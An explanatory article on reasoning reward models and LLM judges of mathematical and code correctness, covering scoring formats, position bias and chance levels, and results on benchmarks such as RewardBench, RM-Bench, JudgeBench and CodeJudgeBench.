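# Reasoning reward models as judges of mathematical and code correctness

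## What a reasoning reward model is and how its verdicts are scored

A reward model scores or ranks another model's answers. Most reward models are language models adapted to evaluate text. A reasoning reward model writes an analysis of the candidate answers, called a critique, before giving its verdict. Writing the critique takes time and computation. The critique's value is easiest to measure on mathematics and programming problems, where an answer key or a set of tests shows which answers are right.

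Reward models came into wide use with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody can write a formula for a good reply, so developers collect people's choices between replies and train a model to predict them. In the usual procedure, described in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), developers copy the language model they want to improve and train the copy on labelled preferences. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the original model so that its answers earn higher scores from the copy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists further uses, including filtering training data and best-of-N, in which a system samples N answers to one question and keeps the one the reward model ranks highest. If a reward model gives high scores to faulty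 solutions, training pushes the language model towards producing them, filtering keeps them in the training data, and best-of-N passes them on to the user.

The word "judge" is broader and covers any language model asked for a verdict on answers, whether or not anyone trained it for the task. A general chatbot told to pick the better of two replies is a judge. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) point out in *JudgeBench* that such a judge can also serve as a reward model, because its preferences can be used in RLHF.

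### Scalar scores and written verdicts

A scalar reward model outputs one number for an answer and writes no text. Its builders usually take a language model and replace or extend its last layers so that it returns a single score r for a question and an answer. Training commonly follows the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

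The formula gives 73% for scores of 2 and 1, and also for scores of 12 and 11, because only the difference counts. A single Bradley–Terry score therefore means little on its own. For mathematics, developers often instead train the model to classify solutions as right or wrong, as Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) describe in *Generative Verifiers*. The model's score, between 0 and 1, then estimates the probability that a solution is correct.

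In the alternative that Zhang and colleagues propose, the model receives a problem and a solution, critiques the solution step by step in prose, and is then asked whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" as the next word. Because one critique can go wrong, they sample 32 critiques of the same solution and average the probabilities.

The terms in this literature overlap. Many papers call any reward model that answers in words "generative". *ReasonGRM* (2025), for example, applies the term to both general chat models such as GPT-4o and purpose-trained critics. But a generative reward model does not always reason before it answers. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that outputs "Yes" or "No" immediately, without a critique. Other models write a critique and then give a number, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*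 (2025) treats these hybrids as a special type.

An algebra problem from Zhang and colleagues' paper illustrates how the two kinds of model work. A line has the equations x = 8 + 2t and y = −1 + 3t, and the task is to write it as y = mx + b. One solution finds t = (x − 8)/2, substitutes to get y = −1 + 3(x − 8)/2, and simplifies this to y = (3/2)x − 23/2. A second solution follows the same steps but ends in y = (3/2)x − 13. The second solution is correct, because 3(x − 8)/2 equals (3/2)x − 12, and subtracting 1 leaves (3/2)x − 13.

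The scalar model gives the −23/2 solution a score of 0.827, meaning roughly "probably correct". Zhang and colleagues' example doesn't include a score for the −13 solution. If the model gave that solution 0.9, it would rank the pair correctly but still put far too much trust in the wrong −23/2 answer. In either case, the score doesn't show which line of the algebra is wrong.

The critique-writing model works through the same −23/2 solution. At the third step it expands the product itself, gets −13, marks the step as wrong and ends with "No". Its score, averaged over the sampled critiques, was 0.438. This is correctly below 0.5, but only slightly, and some of the critiques probably missed the error. Both models had trained only on grade-school word problems, while this problem comes from a harder competition set.

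The gap was much wider on one of those word problems. In it, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off. The solution overlooks the word "each" and gives $8 as the total for both, but the correct total is $16. The scalar model scored this solution at 0.999, and the critique-writing model scored it at 0.0015. Zhang and colleagues chose both examples to illustrate the mechanism, which makes them weak evidence of how often it works.

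Scalar models remain in use because they take little compute and their scores are easy to handle. According to *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), they rely on superficial cues that fail on complex or unfamiliar tasks, while models that reason in text do better on such tasks but give scores with less numerical flexibility.

### Why mathematics and code allow an objective test

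Most preference data record taste, so two people can reasonably disagree about which of two holiday itineraries is better, and a reward model cannot match both preferences. Lambert and colleagues report that test sets left over from earlier RLHF projects have accuracy ceilings of 60 to 70% because the annotators disagree. A reward model that scores 65% on such a set may already be at the ceiling.

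A mathematics problem with a known answer has no such ceiling, because a program can compare each solution's final answer with the key. For code, unit tests run each candidate on chosen inputs and check the outputs. In both cases the label doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. This matters more as problems get harder, because, Tan and colleagues argue, crowd workers under time pressure may favour a longer or more plausible-sounding answer over a correct one. They propose that judges consider, in strict order, whether a response follows the instruction, whether it is correct, and whether its style is good.

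The labels are also imperfect. An answer key checks only the final answer. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as correct when its final answer matches the key, even if the argument behind it is bad. Unit tests miss any bug that no test triggers. Automatic checkers can also make mistakes because of formatting. Tan and colleagues found that their checker had marked some correct responses wrong for this reason, so they had a second language model grade every response and threw out the cases where the model and the checker disagreed. Malik and colleagues checked every mathematics item in their benchmark by hand.

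### Verdict formats and chance levels

Researchers test judges in several formats. In the pairwise format, the judge picks between a right answer and a wrong one. In the single-answer format, it says whether one answer is correct, and a judge used this way is called a verifier. In the one-of-four format, it must find the only right answer among four. A scalar model can use the same scores in every format, choosing the highest-scoring answer when there are several and applying a cut-off when there is one. A judge that writes its verdict can see the four answers together or rate each separately. Malik and colleagues tried both and kept whichever worked better for each model.

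The verdict format affects the result. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 rated answers one at a time from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 distinct values, so many pairs tied. In 3,662 of the tied pairs, the study's reference measure favoured one answer. When GPT-5 compared the answers in these pairs directly, it chose one 97.9% of the time, and accuracy on those pairs was 78.5%.

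A judge's accuracy is meaningful only relative to chance, the score that guessing would get. When the judge sees a pair of answers once, chance is 50%. A judge that always picks the first answer also scores 50% if the right answer comes first half the time. With one right answer among four, chance is 25%. The same judge can therefore score lower on groups of four than on pairs but be further above chance. Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on the same material in both formats. It scored 75.8% on pairs, about 26 points above chance, and 67.5% on groups of four, about 43 points above chance.

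In pairwise comparisons, many judges favor one position regardless of which answer is in it, which is called position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges changed their verdict on 25 to 50% of pairs when the two answers were swapped. Rerunning the judge in the same order does not reveal this bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict each time. Researchers therefore show each pair in both orders and then have to decide how to handle conflicting verdicts.

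One option is to average the scores from the two orders, giving half credit when the judge is right in one and wrong in the other. JudgeBench, a set of pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, is stricter and gives no credit for conflicting verdicts. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) defines a similar measure, "consistent accuracy", which gives credit for a pair only if the judge picks the right answer both times. Three judges with no information about the answers score very differently under the two rules.

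| Uninformed judge | Both orders, averaged | Both orders, consistent verdict required |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a new coin at each showing | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first slot | 50% | 0% |
| Picks an answer at random and keeps to it in both orders | 50% | 50% |

The judge that flips a coin has a one-half chance of being right in each order, so it is right in both a quarter of the time. The judge that always picks the first answer is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its two verdicts always conflict. The third judge picks the same answer in both orders and is right half the time.

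Let f be the share of pairs on which a judge's verdicts conflict. For any judge that never calls a tie, the averaged score is the strict score plus f/2. If such a judge is uninformed, its strict score is (1 − f)/2. Tan and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter model, which the company Skywork trained for judging, scored 53.43% under the strict rule and gave conflicting verdicts on 18.86% of pairs. Averaging would have given it 62.86%.

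Ties shift the chance level again. JudgeBench counts a tie in one order and a correct pick in the other as correct, and two ties as wrong. A judge that chooses at random among first, second and tie, with equal odds, has a 1/9 chance of being right in both orders and a 2/9 chance of being right in one and calling a tie in the other. Its expected score is therefore 33%, compared with 25% for a judge that flips a coin. *mimeo* (2026), a study that uses language models to judge AI agents, makes a related point about consistency, which is that how often two verdicts agree by chance depends on how often the judge uses wins, losses and ties.

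A score below 50% on JudgeBench therefore need not mean that a judge prefers wrong answers. Tan and colleagues use 50% as the random baseline, which suits a judge whose verdict stays the same when the answers swap places. In their appendix, Mistral-7B, a small general model, picked the answer shown first in 624 of 700 showings and scored 7.43%. PandaLM, a model trained for judging, declared a tie in 479 of 700. JudgeLM-13B gave conflicting verdicts on 54.57% of pairs, so it could not have scored above 45.43% even if all its other verdicts were right. Finding out whether a judge prefers wrong answers requires checking whether it is wrong on most of the pairs where its two verdicts agree.

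Scalar models largely escape this penalty because they score each answer separately, so order matters only in a tie. In Nandakishore's tests, swapping the answers changed a scalar reward model's choice on 0.19% of items, against 21.88% for Qwen3-8B, which saw both answers together and wrote a short label without reasoning. When a JudgeBench table includes both a scalar model and a written judge, guessing scores 50% for the scalar model but may score much less for the judge. Nandakishore scored each order separately, without requiring the two verdicts to agree, and under that rule an always-first judge and a random one both scored 50% on JudgeBench's pairs. Percentages from papers that use different scoring rules are not comparable.

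### Judging one answer at a time

A verifier can err by rejecting a correct answer or accepting an incorrect one. Its true positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its true negative rate is the share of incorrect answers it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two rates.

Suppose a verifier judges ten answers, eight right and two wrong. It accepts seven of the right answers and rejects one of the wrong ones, so its true positive rate is 87.5%, its true negative rate is 50%, and its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 68.75%. Its plain accuracy is 80%, because eight of its ten verdicts are correct. A verifier that accepts everything also has a plain accuracy of 80%, but its true negative rate is zero and its balanced accuracy is 50%. Random guessing also has an expected balanced accuracy of 50%, because a verifier that accepts answers with probability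 p has an expected true positive rate of p and an expected true negative rate of 1 − p.

Some authors rescale the measure so that guessing scores zero. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of programs that check the work of AI agents, adds the two rates and subtracts 100, so a constant verdict scores 0 and a perfect verifier scores 100. The verifier in the example would score 37.5. Authors also differ on how to score cases where the verifier gives no usable verdict. *VerifierBench* gives these cases no credit. Zhou and colleagues count each as half an acceptance and half a rejection, so a verifier that never finished its output would have a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing.

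Turning a score between 0 and 1 into a verdict requires a cut-off. With the cut-off at one half, Zhang and colleagues' scalar model accepts the −23/2 solution and their critique-writing model rejects it. Raising the cut-off rejects more wrong answers but also more right ones. Judging a single answer is also harder in one respect than judging a pair, because a pairwise judge can rely on exactly one answer being right and look directly at where the two differ.

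### The two questions

Researchers studying these models repeatedly ask how much a judge's verdicts about correctness improve when it writes an analysis first instead of answering at once. They also ask how much that improvement depends on whether the judge can solve the problem itself.

The line problem shows why the second question is open. The critique-writing model found the error by redoing the algebra, which is most of the work of solving the problem. But a judge could also reject the answer without deriving the right one. At t = 0 the line passes through (8, −1), and putting x = 8 into y = (3/2)x − 23/2 gives 1/2, not −1. Zhou and colleagues note that checking is often easier than solving, as in factorisation, where multiplying two primes is quick but finding them can take very long. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench on the opposite expectation, that a model which cannot reliably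 answer a hard question will also struggle to tell right answers to it from wrong ones. To compare the two views, researchers measure the accuracy of a judge's verdicts alongside its solver accuracy, the share of the same problems it solves correctly.

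## Benchmarks that pair a right answer with a wrong one

Most benchmarks that test judges of correctness pair one right answer with one wrong answer to each problem. The hard part of building them is choosing the wrong answer, because if it also differs from the right one in length, layout or authorship, a judge can score well without checking the mathematics or reading the code.

### Answers by people against answers by models

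Lambert and colleagues released the RewardBench benchmark in 2024 to test reward models on chat, safety and reasoning. Its Reasoning section has 1,431 pairs, 447 in mathematics and 984 in code. The mathematics pairs come from PRM800K, a collection of machine-written solutions to competition problems. In each pair, the right answer is the problem's reference solution and the wrong one is a faulty attempt by a version of GPT-4. The code pairs come from HumanEvalPack, which has 164 programming problems, each with a working and a buggy solution in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. The two versions often differ by only one or two tokens.

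Code pairs outnumber mathematics pairs by more than two to one, so Lambert and colleagues weighted the mathematics pairs more heavily to make each subject count for half of the section score. The weighting matters a good deal for models that are much better at one subject. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading chat model of early 2024, chose correctly on 67.3% of the mathematics pairs and about 98% of the code pairs. Its section score was 82.7%, but would have been about 88% if every pair had counted equally.

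The best score was 97.3%, from ArmoRM, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters. The mathematics scores of weaker models suggest that the right and wrong solutions can be told apart without any mathematics. A scalar model with only 1.4 billion parameters, from the open project OpenAssistant, scored 95.1% on the mathematics pairs, 28 points above GPT-4 Turbo, but only about 60% on code. Another OpenAssistant scalar model scored 4.3% on the mathematics pairs, preferring the wrong solution in 428 of 447.

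A model that knows no mathematics and has no other clue to the right answer should score about 50%. A model can score 95% or 4% only if some feature separates right from wrong answers almost perfectly, and that feature is probably style. People wrote the reference solutions and GPT-4 wrote the faulty ones, so a model that consistently scores one style higher will be nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The OpenAssistant model that scored 4.3% also had extreme scores on code, with 100% in Python and 0.6% in C++ on the same 164 problems.

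The data's second weakness is contamination. Developers often train reward models on PRM800K, which Tan and colleagues think is the likely reason the best models reach 97%. A model that has already seen these problems and solutions may recognise them. Both weaknesses can raise a score without any improvement in judging, and their effects are hard to separate in any one score.

### Two answers from the same model

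One remedy for the style problem is to have a single model write both answers. For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) took problems from the sources that RewardBench had used and sampled several new answers to each from GPT-4o. They checked the answers against the answer key or unit tests and dropped any problem that GPT-4o always solved or always failed, which left 529 mathematics pairs and 228 code pairs. In mathematics, the right and wrong answers both average 720 tokens, so length doesn't help a judge tell them apart.

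To test whether style could mislead the reward models, Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite every answer in two plainer forms, one without Markdown formatting and one cut down to a short summary. Comparing the three versions of the right answer with the three versions of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per pair. Liu and colleagues call three of these easy, because the right answer has the more elaborate style, and three hard, because the wrong answer is longer or better formatted. In the other three, the styles match.

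Scalar models scored poorly. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model overall, averaged 60.6% in mathematics and 54.5% in code over all nine comparisons. On the hard comparisons it scored 28.4% and 30.7%, so it rated a better-presented wrong answer above a plainer right one about seven times in ten. This implies averages of about 77% and 66% on the other six comparisons.

Eurus-RM-7B, one of several models in both rankings, scored 79.9% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs and about 93% on its code pairs. On RM-Bench it scored 60.2% and 56.9%, although the problems came from the same two sources. Part of the drop comes from the decoys, which are designed to lower scores. The errors probably also contribute, since a mistake GPT-4o makes while trying to solve a problem may be harder to notice than a bug in an otherwise identical program.

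A few models try to separate correctness from verbosity by scoring each one. Liu and colleagues tested one of these, Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model. Its correctness scores distinguished good from bad answers on safety questions, but those for right and wrong answers in mathematics and code largely overlapped.

RM-Bench may also be a better guide to training than RewardBench. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models' benchmark scores with the later performance of the language models trained on them. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench (p = 0.07) and 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51), but four reward models are too few to be conclusive. None of the twenty top-ranked models writes an analysis. They are either scalar models or chat models scored by the probability they assign to each answer, so the ranking shows the limits of judging without written reasoning but doesn't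 measure how much reasoning would help.

### JudgeBench and its small samples

JudgeBench, which Tan and colleagues published in the same month as RM-Bench, also takes both answers from GPT-4o and keeps only problems that GPT-4o sometimes solves and sometimes fails, but its problems are harder. The mathematics comes from LiveBench, a regularly updated test that draws on American competitions, and the programming comes from LiveCodeBench, which collects contest problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Only 56 of the 350 pairs are mathematics and 42 are code, while 154 test general knowledge and 98 test other kinds of reasoning.

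Tan and colleagues gave every general model the same prompt, which asks the judge to solve the problem itself before comparing the two candidates. The sets are small, so the table lists some of their results with approximate 95% margins of error, calculated from the scores and the number of pairs.

| Judge | Type | Mathematics (56 pairs) | Coding (42 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | chat model | 75.0% ± 11 | 59.5% ± 15 |
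| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | chat model | 66.1% ± 12 | 64.3% ± 14 |
| o1-preview | reasoning model | 85.7% ± 9 | 85.7% ± 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning model | 80.4% ± 10 | 92.9% ± 8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | scalar reward model | 83.9% ± 10 | 50.0% ± 15 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | scalar reward model | 66.1% ± 12 | 50.0% ± 15 |

In coding, the reasoning models were clearly ahead. DeepSeek-R1 got 39 of 42 pairs right, o1-preview got 36 and GPT-4o got 25. Even with so few pairs, the reasoning models' leads of 33 and 26 percentage points over GPT-4o are too large to be luck. Four of the five scalar models that Tan and colleagues tested scored exactly 50%, no better than guessing, and the fifth scored 54.8%. OpenAI's later reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, got all 42 right.

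The mathematics results are much less clear. Each pair counts for 1.8 percentage points, and o1-preview judged only six more pairs correctly than GPT-4o, 48 against 42. That difference could easily arise by chance between two equally good judges, unless they mostly failed on the same pairs. The five scalar models ranged from 64.3% to 83.9%, and the best of them got 47 pairs right, two more than DeepSeek-R1. On the evidence of JudgeBench alone, a reward model that outputs only a score can match a reasoning model at choosing between solutions to competition mathematics, but does very poorly on contest programming.

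Under JudgeBench's strict rule on conflicting verdicts, written judges lose points that scalar models almost never lose. Some of the scalar models' apparent strength in mathematics may therefore reflect their consistency. The rule can't explain the gap in coding, where written judges scored higher despite it.

Taking every answer from GPT-4o also puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage as a judge, because every pair contains a mistake it made. To measure this effect, Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's accuracy over all subjects fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o was the best judge of Claude's pairs at 53.9%, but this was still slightly below the 56.6% it scored on its own pairs, so Claude's errors seem to be harder to spot in general. GPT-4o's low coding score in the table therefore reflects both its skill as a judge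 and its tendency to repeat its own mistakes.

These results date from 2024 and early 2025, and every judge in the table is now several generations old. The coding pairs soon stopped distinguishing between the best models. In 2025 Gemini-2.5-Pro, a reasoning model from Google, judged nearly all of the pairs correctly.

### New questions with three wrong answers

Malik and colleagues approached contamination differently in the Math subset of RewardBench 2, using 183 previously unpublished questions from people's real conversations with chatbots. The questions range from school geometry and physics to university calculus, chemistry and combinatorics. Malik and colleagues checked the whole benchmark against twenty widely used tests and found no overlap. The questions came without an answer key, so they used the majority answer from several model attempts as a provisional key before checking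 by hand.

The judge has to find one right answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. ArmoRM, which had reached 98.7% on the original mathematics pairs, scored 66.1%, and the best scalar models scored about 70%. These scores are not directly comparable with pairwise scores, because the judge must rank the right answer above three wrong ones instead of one. If the three comparisons were independent, a judge would need to win 89% of pairs to beat all three wrong answers 70% of the time. They are not independent, because they share the same right answer, so the equivalent pairwise score lies somewhere between 70% and 89%.

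General chat and reasoning models used as judges did not consistently outscore the scalar models. Gemini 2.5 Flash led with 81.1%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 both scored about 75%. But GPT-4.1 scored 65.2% and GPT-4o 62.3%, below several scalar models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model than Flash, scored 53.4%. With 183 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. The two Claude models' lead over the best scalar model is within that margin, but the 28-point gap between the two Gemini models is far outside it. Ability alone is unlikely to explain this gap, since Gemini 2.5 Pro is stronger than Flash on most tests. How a judge handles four answers at once, or a rating scale, can evidently matter more than its knowledge of mathematics.

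### Code judged by reading it

Forty-two pairs are too few to rank judges of code. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352. Its problems come from a later version of LiveCodeBench, which has 1,055 contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025, and strong models of 2025 wrote all the answers. The judge may not run code and must decide from the text alone which candidate is correct, although the labels come from running the full set of tests.

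The benchmark has three tasks. In code generation (2,103 pairs), the judge sees a problem and two programs, one that passes every test and one that fails at least one. In code repair (2,409 pairs), it also sees a broken program with its error message, and chooses the better of two attempted fixes. In test generation (840 pairs), each candidate is a test case with an input and an expected output, and one of the two expected outputs is wrong.

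Jiang and colleagues tested 26 judges. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so guessing scores 50%. The overall score is the unweighted average of the three task scores, so a test-generation pair counts almost three times as much as a repair pair.

| Judge | Type | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | thinking | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
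| QwQ-32B | thinking | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | thinking, trained on mathematics and code | 72.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | thinking | 74.9 | 75.1 | 67.3 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | thinking | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| RM-R1-32B | thinking, trained as a judge | 65.8 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 62.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | chat model | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus-14B | trained as a judge | 59.1 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 57.0 |
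| Self-Taught-70B | trained as a judge | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 56.4 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | scalar, trained on code | 57.8 | 51.5 | 56.6 | 55.3 |

Thinking models are trained to produce a long reasoning trace before they reply. On this benchmark, every thinking judge outscored every judge without a thinking mode. The 17 thinking judges averaged between 62.6% and 82.1%, and the other nine between 52.9% and 59.1%. Qwen3-8B, a small general model, scored well above 14- and 70-billion-parameter models trained specifically for judging. Its advantage came from the two tasks that involve programs, but on test generation it scored only 54.1%, close to guessing.

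The scalar models AceCodeRM-7B and AceCodeRM-32B, trained on 89,000 pairs of good and bad code, did little better than chance. On code repair, AceCodeRM-7B scored 45.6%, meaning it rated the failed fix above the working one slightly more often than the reverse.

Most of the chat models without a thinking mode also wrote something before their verdict. Jiang and colleagues used the JudgeBench prompt for all general models, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote its own solution and then analyzed both candidates, but it still scored only 59.1%. The gap between the two groups is therefore mainly between ordinary written analysis and the much longer traces of models trained to reason. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to habits such as self-verification, in which a model checks its own steps.

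Training a thinking model to be a judge did not help on these tasks. RM-R1 is a pair of reasoning reward models that write their own grading criteria before comparing answers. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 62.6%, 5 points below the model it started from, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. It also scored about 10 points below Qwen3-32B and 14 below QwQ-32B, which are the same size and have no special training as judges.

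Four of the 14-billion-parameter models allow an even closer comparison, because three were developed from the fourth. The starting model, another distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 64.7%. RM-R1-14B, which was trained to judge, scored 63.1%. DeepCoder-14B, which was trained to write code, scored 66.0%, and AceReason-Nemotron-14B, which Nvidia trained first on mathematics problems and then on code problems, scored 73.9%. The largest gain in judging thus came from training that involved no judging. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the data used to train judges contain too little code and too much general human preference. The comparison is imperfect because they ran the models trained as judges with their developers' own prompts and the others with the JudgeBench prompt.

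### Where the difficulty labels come from

CodeJudgeBench also divides its pairs into easy, medium and hard. In code generation, judges scored between 36.6% and 62.2% on hard pairs, with most below 50%. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 98.9% on easy pairs and 62.2% on hard ones, and Qwen3-32B fell from 97.7% to 47.4%. At first glance, reasoning seems to stop helping once problems become difficult.

Jiang and colleagues gave every pair to a group of the best-performing judges and labelled its difficulty by the share of them that chose correctly. The labels reflect how well those judges did on each pair rather than how difficult the problem is. The same judges' low scores on hard pairs are therefore partly a result of how the pairs were selected.

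This effect can be strong. Suppose three judges choose answers by flipping coins, and a pair counts as hard when at most one of them is right. Half of all pairs will be hard, and the judges' average accuracy will be 25% on those pairs and 75% on the others. If they flipped again, they would average 50% on both groups, because no pair is harder than any other.

Some of the pattern is genuine, because real judges don't choose at random. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far too weak to have been among the best-performing judges, but it scored 43.9% on the 829 hard code-generation pairs, clearly below chance. Judges evidently share some mistakes, so when the strongest of them prefer a wrong program, others tend to prefer it too. The scalar model AceCodeRM-7B scored 50.7% on the same pairs and does not seem to share these mistakes, probably because it can't analyze the code well enough to be misled by it.

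Labelling errors would also end up in the hard group, where scores are lowest. If a problem's tests miss a bug, the program labelled correct may be faulty, and strong judges that notice the bug will vote against the label. Their correct verdicts will count as mistakes, and the pair will count as hard. Nobody has reported how many such pairs CodeJudgeBench contains. Testing how judges cope with difficult problems requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on judges, such as how often models solve the problem themselves.

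### Order, authorship and ties

Although the benchmark is large, its scores still depend on the order in which the answers appear. Moving the right program from first place to second changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. RM-R1-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet favored the second answer in all three tasks. Qwen3-32B did better with the right answer first in code generation and second in code repair, so a fixed adjustment cannot correct its bias. Gemini-2.5-Pro was the least affected by order.

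Accuracy also depended on which model had written the code. When shown only the programs, twelve judges averaged 79.5% on pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69.3% on pairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62.1% on pairs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jiang and colleagues take this variation as a sign that judges respond to coding style or formatting as well as to correctness. Much of it may have a simpler explanation, because each set contains only problems on which the model that wrote the code sometimes failed, and a weaker model fails on easier problems and makes more visible errors. But difficulty cannot explain why the ranking of the judges changes. QwQ-32B was relatively strong on Claude's code, while RM-R1-32B did relatively better on Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

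Explanations helped judges a little. Average accuracy across the same twelve judges was 71.4% when they saw the whole reply, 70.3% when they saw only the code, and 69.3% when Jiang and colleagues also removed the comments. Gemini-2.5-Pro, however, did slightly better without the surrounding text. Earlier developers had often given their judges only the code.

Judging each program separately worked much worse than comparing two. When ten thinking models scored each program from 1 to 5, the two programs in a pair received the same score between 37% and 60% of the time. Qwen3-14B ranked the right program higher in 45.5% of pairs, ranked it lower in 7.6%, and tied on the remaining 46.9%. When its scores differed, it was right about 86% of the time. Breaking its ties at random would bring its accuracy to about 69%, against about 74% when it saw both programs together, so its poor result comes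 mostly from the coarse scale. Other models did judge worse when they scored programs separately. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters ranked the wrong program higher in 31.5% of pairs and the right one higher in only 21.1%.

A scale of 1 to 5 is also a poor fit for the task because a program is either correct or not. A judge that rates both programs correct will give both a 5, and one that finds a fault in each will give both a low score. A pairwise judge avoids such ties because it has to choose one.

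Jiang and colleagues also tested the judges in a setting closer to best-of-N selection. They sampled five programs for each problem and paired every correct one with every incorrect one. A judge earned credit for a correct program only if it preferred that program to all the incorrect ones. Random guessing would therefore succeed half the time when one of the five programs was incorrect, but only about 6% of the time when four were.

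Gemini-2.5-Pro earned credit in 81.9% of cases when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the programs, but in only 42.5% when it had written them itself. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better on Gemini-2.5-Pro's programs, at 44.3%. AceReason-Nemotron-14B had beaten Qwen3-14B on average in pairs, but here it scored 29.9% on Gemini-2.5-Pro's programs, compared with 37.2% for Qwen3-14B. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to AceReason's position bias. The main ranking hides that kind of bias because it averages over both orders, but requiring an unbroken run of correct choices exposes it.

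### What a ranking cannot separate

The evidence that reasoning models make better judges is strong for code and weaker for mathematics. On code, two benchmarks with different answer writers both show a gap well beyond sampling error, though they are not fully independent because both draw their contest problems from LiveCodeBench. On mathematics, JudgeBench has too few pairs, and good scalar models score about as well as many judges that write out their evaluations, both there and on RewardBench 2.

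A higher ranking for reasoning models doesn't establish that reasoning improved their verdicts, because these models also tend to be newer, to have seen more mathematics and code in training, and to solve more problems on their own. Tan and colleagues found that judges' overall accuracy on JudgeBench was close to their accuracy at solving the same problems, so some models may judge better simply because they are better at solving the problems.

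In CodeJudgeBench, the most closely matched models with and without long reasoning are two 32-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which was trained on large amounts of code, scored 57.2%. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, which is Qwen2.5-32B trained to imitate R1's reasoning, scored 67.7%. But imitating R1 also changed what the model can solve, so its higher score may come from better problem-solving, longer reasoning about each pair, or both. Separating these explanations takes an experiment in which one model judges the same pairs with and without reasoning.

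## The same judge with and without written reasoning, a reference answer or code execution

Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, suits comparing a judge with and without written reasoning because each model can run with or without thinking mode, in which it writes a long trace before replying. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 judges, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, in both modes on RewardBench.

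### Thinking mode on and off

Jayarao and colleagues gave each judge the same prompt with thinking on and off, containing the question and the two candidate answers, and showed every pair in both orders. The scores evidently average the two orders. To help the judges that had thinking switched off, they also tried worked examples of judged pairs, a rubric listing what to check, a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a vote over three separate verdicts. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench's Reasoning section.

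| Setting | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Computation (plain judge = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 51.5% | 65.8% | 77.1% | 1 |
| Thinking off, three votes | 52.1% | 65.7% | 77.8% | 3.0 |
| Thinking off, seven worked examples | 51.0% | 66.1% | 79.2% | 8.7 to 10.0 |
| Thinking off, rubric | 51.7% | 63.4% | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| Thinking off, reference answer | 50.1% | 74.4% | 85.7% | 1.6 |
| Thinking on | 70.3% | 86.9% | 96.1% | 2.5 to 4.3 |

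Thinking mode raised accuracy by 19 to 21 percentage points at every judge size. The 4B judge misjudged 23% of pairs without it and 4% with it.

Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. For the two larger judges, three votes used more computation than thinking mode but changed accuracy by less than a point. Voting corrects mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, so these judges were probably making the same mistakes each time. Giving the judge seven worked examples used about nine times as much computation as the plain judge, because it has to read them again for every pair, and improved accuracy by at most two points.

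The 4B judge was right both with and without thinking on 79.9% of the Reasoning pairs, and wrong both ways on 1.9%. It was right only with thinking on 16.6% and only without thinking on 1.7%, so thinking corrected about ten wrong verdicts for each correct one it reversed.

These shares imply an accuracy of 81.6% with thinking off, not the 77.1% in the table. In RewardBench's other three sections, the two ways of calculating accuracy agree to within 0.2 points. The gap here probably comes from the extra weight that RewardBench gives to mathematics pairs. If so, the two figures together determine the score in each subject, and thinking would have raised the 4B judge from about 65% to 95% in mathematics and from about 89% to 97% in code.

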